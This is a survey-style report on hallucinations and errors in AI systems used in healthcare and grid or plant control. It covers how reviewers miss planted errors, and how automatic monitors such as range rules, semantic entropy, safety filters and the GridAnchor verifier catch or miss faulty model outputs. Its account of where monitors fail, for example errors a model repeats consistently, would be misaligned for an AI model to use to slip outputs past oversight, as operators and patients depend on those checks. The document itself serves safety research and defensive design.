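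Giving a discharge note more weight than a stranger's post online is normally sensible for a model, and a junior doctor would do the same. It becomes a weakness when models also write the notes. If an AI scribe makes an error and a doctor signs the note without noticing, the next model to read it can treat the error as reliable because the note is signed.

It isn't obvious how a summariser should handle the cold milk recommendation. Leaving it out silently edits a medical record, while repeating it without comment is faithful to the source but misleads the reader. The summariser should probably report the recommendation and flag it as unusual, but a test that scores answers only as "accepted" or "rejected" may not give that response a higher score.

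These tests measure how often a model fails once a false detail is present, not how often real records contain one. Some test sets are also hard by design. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses 260 prompts to test for hallucination, including 131 chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated on them every time. Failure rates on such a set can be used to rank models but not to predict errors per patient.

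### Structures that appear or vanish in scans

When a neural network fills in the measurements that a fast MRI scan skips, it can remove a real tumour or draw a vessel that isn't there. Antun and colleagues (2020) tested several reconstruction networks and found that some failed to show small structural changes, such as a tumour, and that tiny disturbances to the input could produce severe false patterns. In some cases, giving the network more measurements made the image worse.

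In the fastMRI challenge, a public contest held the same year, radiologists judged accelerated brain scans for which the full measurements also existed. The organisers, Muckley and colleagues, published examples of false anatomy in the entries. One network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another added a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft.

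Average image scores are bad at detecting small structures that a network has erased or invented. A lesion 5 mm across covers about 20 pixels of a 256 × 256 image with 1 mm pixels, or 0.03% of the picture, so a network can erase it and still score almost as well. A false vessel may only lead to an unnecessary second scan, but when a tumour is erased, nobody has a reason to order another scan.

Most of the networks in these studies produced one fixed image without sampling, so strictly speaking they weren't generative models. Their errors show the danger of filling gaps with typical anatomy but shouldn't be counted as hallucinations by generative models.

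*MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models with questions about pictures, some of them medical, without attaching any picture. The models often described one anyway, in specific detail, and different models invented different details. In a hospital, a doctor who asks an assistant about an X-ray that failed to upload may get a plausible report on it.

### Doses and devices

A scribe can affect a dose without being connected to a pump. In another Davis draft, the scribe added "increase dose if symptoms improve", which contradicted the doctor's plan. This is a feedback rule with the wrong sign, so a patient who followed it would take more of the drug as they needed it less, and might keep raising the dose until side effects appeared.

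How a wrong number harms the patient depends on what the number does, as in the reactor example. Take a drug that flows into a vein at a constant rate R. If the body clears it at a rate CL and its half-life is h, the level in the blood after time t is

C(t) = (R/CL)·(1 − 2^(−t/h)).

If a misplaced decimal point makes R ten times too high, the drug level settles at ten times the intended level. With a half-life of two hours, it passes the intended final level after about 18 minutes and reaches five times that level after two hours. For many drugs this would kill the patient, even though the system is stable in the control engineer's sense that a bounded error has a bounded effect.

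In an automated insulin system, a wrong setting can also change how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose a patient's glucose is 10 mmol/L, the target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. The right correction is two units. If an AI assistant copies the patient's settings from an old record and enters the effect of one unit as 1 instead of 2, the controller orders four units. Glucose then falls toward 2 mmol/L, which can cause a seizure. Entering the target as 5 instead of 6 would have left glucose only 1 mmol/L too low. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so it can't correct the overdose by itself.

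A pump with programmed dose limits would probably stop the tenfold error, but it may well allow the doubled insulin correction because four units is an ordinary dose. These examples are calculated rather than taken from reported incidents. The error rates for notes and planted details don't measure how often a model that recommends doses gets one badly wrong.

### Documented and potential harm

None of the scribe evaluations above reports an injured patient. The severity scores at Davis are doctors' estimates of what could have happened if a draft had not been corrected, and the Veterans Health Administration used staged visits. The Dutch clinic's errors occurred in actual use, but staff caught them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that clinicians considered their scribe safe as long as somebody checked each note before submission, so they were judging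 the scribe and the clinician together. The study relied on clinicians auditing their own notes.

Few researchers have looked for harm to patients, so the lack of reports is weak reassurance. The review *AI Scribes in Health Care* calls the effect on clinical outcomes a major unexamined area. A study that compares notes with recordings would not detect a bleed caused by an error in a note two weeks earlier, and a sample of 356 notes is too small to find a harm that follows one visit in 10,000.

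Some well-known failures of medical software should be counted separately because they don't involve a generative model. Examples include a sepsis alarm that misses half its cases and a conventional insulin algorithm that gives an overdose after a bad sensor reading. Such failures can seriously harm people, but including them would make the record on hallucination look worse than the evidence supports.

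The clearest published case of harm from an LLM's advice happened outside the hospital. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it listed bromide without a specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so that answer was perhaps misleading rather than false.

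## How well people catch the errors

Most of the systems described so far depend on a person to stop a bad output. A doctor signs the note, an engineer approves the relay setting, or an operator presses Y or N. How well this works depends largely on what the person compares the output with.

### What counts as a check

Verification means checking an output against something independent of the model that produced it. Many common checks don't meet that definition.

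Suppose an operator wants to move some customers to another feeder, adding 150 amps to that feeder's load. An assistant reports that the feeder is carrying 380 amps and is rated for 600, so it will carry 530 after the switch. But the 380-amp reading is an hour old. The feeder is now carrying 480 amps, and the switch would take it to 630, above its rating.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Reread the answer | It is clear, and 380 amps is an ordinary load |
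| Ask the same assistant again | It reads the same old value and gives the same answer |
| Redo the sum | 380 + 150 is indeed 530 |
| Read the feeder's ammeter | It shows 480, so the answer is wrong |

The operator can catch this error only by checking the ammeter, because the assistant added correctly but used the wrong current. Redoing the sum would catch a mistake in the addition, which the ammeter would not show. The operator doesn't know in advance which step went wrong, so an important answer needs both checks. Checking the ammeter doesn't help if it is stuck and the assistant took its value from there.

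Asking a model the same question again can show that it was guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, but it won't reveal an error that the model repeats. A second model may make the same error, as Bahi and Masrur's forecasting models tended to.

Rereading a model's output verifies it only if the reader knows something the model didn't supply. A doctor checking a draft note, for example, can compare it with her memory of the visit.

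### What a reviewer needs

To stop an error, a reviewer needs time, independent information, enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, and the authority to reject it.

People checking a model's output usually run short of time first. Primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. That is 36 seconds per message, hardly enough to open the patient's chart. The review *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, or an hour and a half for 20 patients. In the flood of 1,000 alarms an hour that Kroposki describes, an operator working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each.

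Assistants can also give staff more to review. One New York health system generated a draft reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the 75 professionals in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts.

Independent information tends to be missing where an assistant is most useful. For example, an operator would have no reading to compare with the estimate for an unmetered bus in Bahi and Masrur's network.

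People recognise a wrong answer partly because they have worked out many right ones, and they may lose that ability if an assistant does the work for years. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI could cause operational technology staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. This loss is hard to monitor and may go unnoticed while the assistant is working. When the assistant fails, operators with less practice have to recognise the failure and run the plant by hand.

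*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem older than LLMs, in which operators of highly automated plants spend long periods only monitoring, then suddenly have to act when an alarm goes off. Fluent text may make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood the material well, although they had learned the least. None of this research measures skill loss among operators who use LLMs. A utility could measure it by giving its operators a simulated shift without the assistant each year and comparing the results.

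Authority matters because reviewers who can't refuse an output can do little to stop an error. A nurse who doubts a signed dose may have to find the doctor before acting on that doubt. A plant operator who stops the line over a suspicious setpoint loses production to prevent harm that might not have happened, and may have to justify the stop to a manager if the setpoint turns out to be correct. There is less evidence on authority than on the other three, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on automation appears to vary with accountability.

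### One missed error every five days

If a system produces N outputs a day, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the number of missed errors per day is

m = N·e·(1 − c).

If a model produces 200 outputs a day with a 1% error rate, and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, then 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2 errors are missed each day, or one every five days. That is 73 a year, even with a fairly accurate model and a very good reviewer. The table shows how the number of missed errors changes with the two rates.

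| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | One every 5 days |
| 1% | 35% | 1.3 a day |
| 0.1% | 90% | One every 50 days |
| 0.1% | 50% | One every 10 days |
| 0.1% | None | One every 5 days |

In the last row, the vendor makes the model ten times more accurate, but everyone stops checking its output as a result, so as many errors get through as before.

A catch rate of about 90% is possible under some conditions. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. But errors were so common in those notes that reviewers had good reason to look for them. Here the reviewer has to find two wrong outputs among 200 a day. Checking them all would take two hours at 36 seconds each, or 15 hours at 4.5 minutes each.

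People also pay less attention when errors are rare. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. Someone with several jobs to do will naturally shift attention away from the one that hardly ever needs it. This is reasonable for any single output, since there is a 99% chance that checking will find nothing.

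When errors are rare, a warning light on doubtful outputs can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system produces 200 outputs on an average day, 2 of them wrong, and the light flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. It would flag an average of 1.8 wrong outputs and 9.9 right ones a day, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. For half of its warnings to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the right outputs. False alarms take time to clear, and they are a common reason why people stop using an aid, which human factors researchers call disuse.

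### Trials with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers usually test for it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the clearest trial with an LLM, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Researchers gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

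The doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right on only about 62% of the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison and found that they were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI.

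Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

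The 35% row in the table above comes from this result and shows the best catch rate for any of the four errors. The researchers suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most drafts were fine. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the error rate.

Experience helps, although it doesn't remove the problem. In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

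| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were only category labels, with none of the fluent argument an LLM would add, so automation bias clearly doesn't require persuasive text.

People resist bad advice much better in some settings. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice 29 times. The rate per wrong suggestion is higher than 7%, since many of the 560 suggestions were right and couldn't have caused this error. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

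All of these experiments made errors far more common than they would be in a good product. Between 22% and 50% of the advice was wrong in the first two experiments, as was the advice on 30% of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms. A much lower error rate would have left too few errors to study. At 1%, the 264 case reviews in the Pakistani trial would have included only two or three. The catch rates may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in daily work, where they can go for days without seeing one.

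### When the advice helps

Several trials have found that AI advice improves decisions on average. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. With an assistant that listened and suggested diagnoses, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer. (The doctors without AI couldn't look anything up, and the assistant's maker is among the authors' affiliations.)

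Automation bias is easy to overestimate. In one study, when the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 55.8% of cases. For consultations without AI, the software also generated suggestions that the doctors never saw, and the doctors still agreed with the wrong ones 38.8% of the time. Doctors and models make similar errors on hard cases. The remaining 17 percentage points may be due to the advice, although the difference was not statistically significant.

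People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to an LLM scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which doctors with AI scored higher than doctors without it, but neither trial showed that a doctor with AI automatically does better than the AI alone.

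There is no contradiction between better averages and automation bias. Suppose right advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the average change is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 points.

Advice breaks even when it is right 75% of the time. A hospital might accept the six-point gain because most of its cases get better, but a grid operator might not if the 10% included a switching error that blacked out a city.

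There is less evidence from routine use. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. They take this as evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. The result makes wholesale copying less likely, but such a comparison would probably miss a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in a hundred.

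### Explanations, confidence ratings and training

An explanation should help if it gives the reader something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. One group got no advice. The other three groups got, respectively, GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

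Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice, while the other two formats made no significant difference. However, GPT-4 was itself right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain answer (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where advice could make the most difference.

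When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists using the ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis as its top entry in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for the other formats. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so the list format may not fully explain the difference. More worryingly, whether GPT-4's explanation was correct made little difference to how often radiologists agreed with the model, possibly because many of them didn't check it.

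*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile the mixed results in this field. Earlier research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem, but can increase it otherwise. In a control room, "the feeder is at 480 amps, see meter 7" would be a useful explanation because the operator can check the meter. Four paragraphs on why voltage collapse is unlikely would mostly make the operator more confident in the assistant's answer.

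Confidence ratings from outside the model may help people catch its errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

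The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them produced the effect. It also made the traffic light's task easier than it would be in real use, because people had planted the errors. The light averaged the ratings of three LLMs from different families, and there was no reason to expect those models to share the planted errors. They may well share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light would then be green.

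Training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure how much the training helped. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that researchers reached a similar conclusion about brief training. They want organisations to test the staff and the algorithm together, including with an algorithm that performs badly.

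Another method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance, and the pathologists who resisted most bad advice had answered first. This takes longer, though, because the person does the whole task before seeing the machine's answer. A utility could reserve it for switching orders and let operators read routine summaries as usual.

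### From doctors to operators

There seem to be no comparable trials with grid or plant operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for a neural network that recommends how to prepare for equipment failures on a grid. The test measures completion time, the number of control actions, remaining limit violations, trust and heart rate. But the reported results come from a single pilot participant, which is enough to improve the software but far too few to estimate how often operators catch errors.

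Amazu and colleagues had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of 23 had an AI support system. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep an overheating reactor running for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. The three scenarios involved equipment failures, such as a lost nitrogen supply, rather than wrong advice from the AI. The same simulator would be well suited to a trial with errors planted in the AI's advice.

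Automation bias probably affects control-room operators too, since researchers first described it in aviation, where the work is much closer to theirs than to a clinician's, but the clinical percentages probably don't apply to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to be careful. This suggests that experienced operators might do better than participants in the average study, though the doctors who missed the child's ketoacidosis were also experts at a familiar task.

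Operators have some advantages over doctors. They can often check a claim about the plant's current state against an instrument in a few seconds, and if the claim is false, the plant's behavior will soon show it. A recommended action is harder to check because no meter shows what the voltage will be after a switching operation. The operator would have to run a simulation, and there may be no time for one during an emergency.

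## Automatic checks between the model and the equipment

Software can often simulate a recommended action in a fraction of a second, and it checks as thoroughly after a week without errors as it did before. But a program can only compare an output with the information its designers gave it, so every automatic check misses some kinds of error.

On the rural feeder, the dispatcher should have ordered the battery to charge at 2,000 kW but wrote 0200, so the voltage at one bus reached 1.063 p.u., above the limit of 1.05.

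### Format and range rules

The simplest checks reject a message that has the wrong format or contains an impossible value. GridMind stores every result in a fixed record, with fields such as the cost and the lowest voltage. Argonne National Laboratory programmed it to start a recovery routine when a solver returns an incomplete or malformed record.

A range check would reject an order to charge a 2,500 kW battery at 20,000 kW, but it would pass a mistaken order for 200 kW because that is a normal rate. A stricter rule could reject any order that differs greatly from the last one. It would catch the 200 kW error if the battery had been charging at 2,000 kW fifteen minutes earlier, but it would also block a correct order to charge much more slowly when the wind drops.

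Bahi and Masrur used the errors they planted to test both kinds of rule and a cap on renewable output, which was based on the highest values for that month and time of day. Together, the rules caught 72% of the hallucinated messages when the alarm threshold was set so that 1% of sound messages triggered it. That is good for a check that takes less than a millisecond, although some of the planted errors, such as mistakes in units, were probably easy to spot.

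### Numbers from a trusted solver

In solver grounding, the LLM turns a request into a call to a trusted program, and the assistant reports only the numbers the program returns. GridMind also checks that the solver converged and that its solution balances supply and demand to within 10⁻⁴ p.u. If either check fails, it tries other settings or another algorithm, or asks the user. These checks don't cover every total the assistant prints, which may be how the 374 MW gap described earlier reached the user.

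*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, lists three ways a reported number can still be wrong. It can be inaccurate, it can break a physical limit, or the assistant can misreport it. For the last of these, the tutorial defines a faithfulness score,

Faith = (1/K)·Σₖ 1[|rₖ − zₖ| ≤ εₖ],

where rₖ is a number in the report, zₖ is the solver's value for it, εₖ is the tolerance, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A report that gives 20 voltages and turns 1.062 into 1.026 scores 95%, even though that was the only voltage above the limit. A control room should therefore probably withhold any report that scores below 100%.

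An LLM can also answer without running the solver. After a model invented a capacity of 127 MW, Shamseldein added a program that recognises capacity questions and sends them straight to the capacity tool. A second program scans answers for phrases such as "50 MW" and adds a warning if no calculation tool ran. It doesn't check that the number came from the tool, so the LLM could run a voltage study and still invent a capacity without triggering the warning. Shamseldein acknowledges this gap and also expects the scanner to miss numbers in more conversational wording.

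A harder problem is that the LLM may formulate the task wrongly and the solver may then correctly solve the wrong version. Suppose two power stations must supply 100 MW. Station A costs €20 per MWh and can produce 60 MW. Station B costs €50 per MWh, and its line can carry 50 MW. The cheapest schedule takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, for €3,200 an hour. If the LLM leaves out the line limit, the solver still returns that schedule. The error appears only when A drops to 40 MW for repairs and the program schedules 60 MW from B, 10 MW more than its line can carry.

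*ORSMT* (2026) points out that a correct optimum doesn't show whether the program solved the intended problem. *SemOPT* (2026) separates errors that make a program solve the wrong problem from those that make it crash or leave it without a feasible solution, which running the solver is enough to reveal.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, look for these errors by changing the numbers in the problem and checking that the answer responds as it must. In the example, setting the line limit to zero should make it impossible to supply 100 MW, but the faulty program would still return €3,200. The method needs no reference answer, and its tests are designed so that a correct program always passes. They flagged none of the correct programs, while an earlier method based on a tuned threshold flagged 54.9% of them.

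These checks caught 56.1% of the core formulation errors, so passing them is only weak evidence that a program is correct. Wrong units are especially hard to detect. If the LLM enters A's cost in cents instead of euros, raising that cost still raises the total, as it should, so the check misses the error. Li and Hai can expose some of these errors by swapping all the data for two interchangeable items, which should leave the total unchanged, but this doesn't work for an item that has no interchangeable partner.

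### Asking the model several times

Another check samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. If group j contains a share pⱼ of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

Suppose an operator's assistant answers "Which breaker tripped?" ten times. If all ten answers name breaker 12, H is 0, whatever the wording. If five name breaker 12, three name 21 and two name 14, H is 1.03, and the software should treat the answer as a guess. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that measuring uncertainty token by token counts different wordings of one correct answer as uncertainty, and that grouping answers by meaning corrects this.

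However, if the alarm log in the prompt names the wrong breaker, all ten answers will probably repeat the error and H will be 0. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 samples. They measured detection by the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

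The scores are low partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. More worryingly, they also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that repeated across samples, or slightly more. They tested Qwen and Llama models that are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

Checking with a different model can help catch errors that the first model repeats. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on one model's internal activations. When they added a second model's activations, the detector's scores on repeated errors rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. This approach works for mistakes that come from the model itself, but two models that read the same faulty alarm log can both name the wrong breaker.

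### Simulating the order first

For the 200 kW order, a digital twin would predict 1.063 p.u., and the software could block the order before it reached the battery.

The prediction depends on the wind forecast, though. If the forecast in the example is 5 MW when 8 MW of wind and solar power is available, the simulated zone exports 2.25 MW less than the real one, the predicted voltage is about 1.041, and the order passes. The check that Bahi and Masrur built this way was good at finding wrong voltage estimates but nearly useless on wrong forecasts, because it took the forecasts as inputs.

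### Safety filters

Blocking an order leaves the question of what the equipment should do instead. A safety filter answers it by finding the closest acceptable command. Suppose the system follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and h(x) measures how far it is from a limit, so that h is positive inside the limit and zero on it. Du and Chan give the standard filter as

minimise ‖u − u_LLM‖² over u,
subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

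The filter picks the command u closest to the LLM's proposal, u_LLM, among commands that don't move the system towards the limit too quickly. The function α sets the permitted speed, which falls to zero at the limit. If an acceptable command exists everywhere inside the limit, h is a control barrier function, and the system can't cross the limit as long as the equations are right.

For example, the temperature deviation x in the self-heating reactor grew at the rate dx/dt = x + u, and a misplaced decimal point had cut the controller's gain from 3 to 0.3. With the limit at x = 1 and α set to 2h, the filter requires cooling of at least 3x − 2.

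| Deviation x | Cooling the controller proposes | Least cooling allowed | Cooling applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | None | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The filter doesn't change the controller's commands until x reaches about 0.74. After that, it slows the rise in temperature, which continues to just below the limit. The temperature never returns to its target, because the filter enforces the limit but doesn't correct the gain. An operator who saw only that no limit had been broken might not realise that the controller had stopped working.

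The filter also relies on the thermometer. If the thermometer reads 0.2 too low, the true deviation settles at 1.3, well over the limit. If the cooler can provide at most 0.8, no command can hold the reactor at a deviation of 1, so the designers would have to set the limit at 0.8 or lower.

### Falling back on a conventional controller

The simplest fallback is to keep the last accepted value when the LLM fails to answer. This usually works for a voltage setpoint, which may stay right for hours, but an order to charge a battery at 2 MW can be wrong fifteen minutes later if the wind has dropped.

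A better fallback is a conventional controller that engineers have already tested. Du and Chan describe predictive filters that accept a proposed action only if this controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards.

Suppose an LLM proposes switching off the reactor's cooling for one second, and the cooler's maximum is 0.8. If the temperature deviation starts at 0.25, it would rise to 0.68, and the backup could bring it down. If it starts at 0.3, it would reach 0.82, where even full cooling is too weak. The filter therefore has to reject the proposal at 0.3, while the temperature still looks safe. A fallback triggered by an alarm at the limit would act too late.

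### How GridAnchor works

Bahi and Masrur's verifier, GridAnchor, combines several of these checks. It sits between the three agents and the feeder and runs every 15 minutes.

GridAnchor first calculates residuals, which are differences between values that should agree. At a bus with a meter, it compares the estimator's voltage, the meter's reading, and the voltage that a simplified grid model derives from the forecasts. If these are 1.020, 1.034 and 1.033 p.u., the estimator is probably wrong. If they are 1.033, 1.034 and 1.020, the forecaster is probably wrong. Most buses have no meter, so there GridAnchor can only compare the estimate with the forecasts. It also compares the total power at the substation with the sum of the forecasts, each claim with its last accepted value, and the dispatcher's stated results with the expected effects of its order.

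A small neural network turns the residuals into a suspicion score for each of about 300 claims. Bahi and Masrur trained it on planted errors, using the same eight types as in the tests. To decide how high a score has to be, GridAnchor compares it with scores from separate days without planted errors. If n sound claims of the same kind have scores sᵢ, the p-value of a new claim with score s is

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s)/(n + 1).

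If nine of 999 sound claims score at least as high as the new claim, its p-value is 0.01. If new sound claims resemble the old ones, at most 5% of them will have a p-value of 0.05 or less.

Testing 300 claims at that level would still produce about 15 false flags at every step. GridAnchor therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position i where

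p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ q·i/m.

The procedure finds the claim with the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that claim and every claim with a smaller p-value. The setting q, here 0.1, is the limit that the average share of false flags should stay under. With five claims and p-values of 0.001, 0.03, 0.045, 0.2 and 0.6, the thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, so the procedure flags the first three.

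If GridAnchor flags nothing, the dispatcher's order goes through unchanged. Otherwise, it tries to identify which agent made the original error. It was right in 82.2% of the steps with a planted error. Blaming the first flagged agent in the chain was right only 64.5% of the time, because a bad voltage estimate also makes good forecasts look wrong.

GridAnchor then replaces suspicious forecasts with the last values that passed the checks, reruns the estimator, and replaces any voltages that still look wrong with its own reconstructions. If any of the dispatcher's inputs have changed, the dispatcher writes a new order.

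If GridAnchor still flags the dispatcher's message, it repairs the order with a safety filter:

minimise (u − u_D)ᵀW(u − u_D) + ρ·Σₙ sₙ over u and s ≥ 0,
subject to v_min + m − s ≤ v + S·Δp(u) ≤ v_max − m + s,
with u within the limits of the batteries and the curtailment.

Here u_D is the dispatcher's order, and W puts changes to batteries and curtailment on a common scale. The estimated voltage at each bus is v, and S·Δp(u) is the voltage change the order should cause. The margin m keeps the predicted voltages a little inside the band. The slack s lets the program return an answer even when it can't meet every limit, but a large penalty ρ keeps it from breaking limits when it can meet them all.

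For the 200 kW order, the filter has to lower the voltage from 1.063 p.u. to about 1.043, the limit minus GridAnchor's margin of 0.0067, which requires exporting about 2 MW less. If the battery is rated at 2.5 MW, the smallest change by this measure raises charging from 0.2 to only 0.4 MW and curtailment from 25% to 47%. The bus voltage stays within the limit, but the feeder curtails 1.8 MW that the battery was supposed to store. Because the filter has no information about what the dispatcher should have written, asking the dispatcher again before applying the filter can save a lot of energy.

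Bahi and Masrur first set the margin too small. They calculated 0.0017 p.u. from clean voltage estimates, which covered only 33.2% of the prediction errors when GridAnchor repaired orders in calibration runs. They then measured the errors at those repairs and raised the margin to 0.0067 p.u. On the test days, the larger margin covered 95.6% of prediction errors, close to the 95% target, but only 84.0% while an error in the forecaster or estimator was active.

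They also tried replacing suspicious voltages with the last accepted values instead of reconstructed ones. The old voltages differed so much from the current ones that the filter needed a margin of 0.032 p.u., and it curtailed 1,434 MWh on the validation days, compared with 158 MWh for the expert controller.

### What GridAnchor detected

Bahi and Masrur scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of messages with hallucinations that the check flags. A perfect check scores 1, while random flagging would score about 0.04 because 3.7% of the messages contained hallucinations.

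| Check | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |
| Conventional bad-data test | 0.576 | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 |
| Digital twin | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |
| Autoencoder (detects unusual messages) | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Self-consistency | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Self-consistency, given the tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
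| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |

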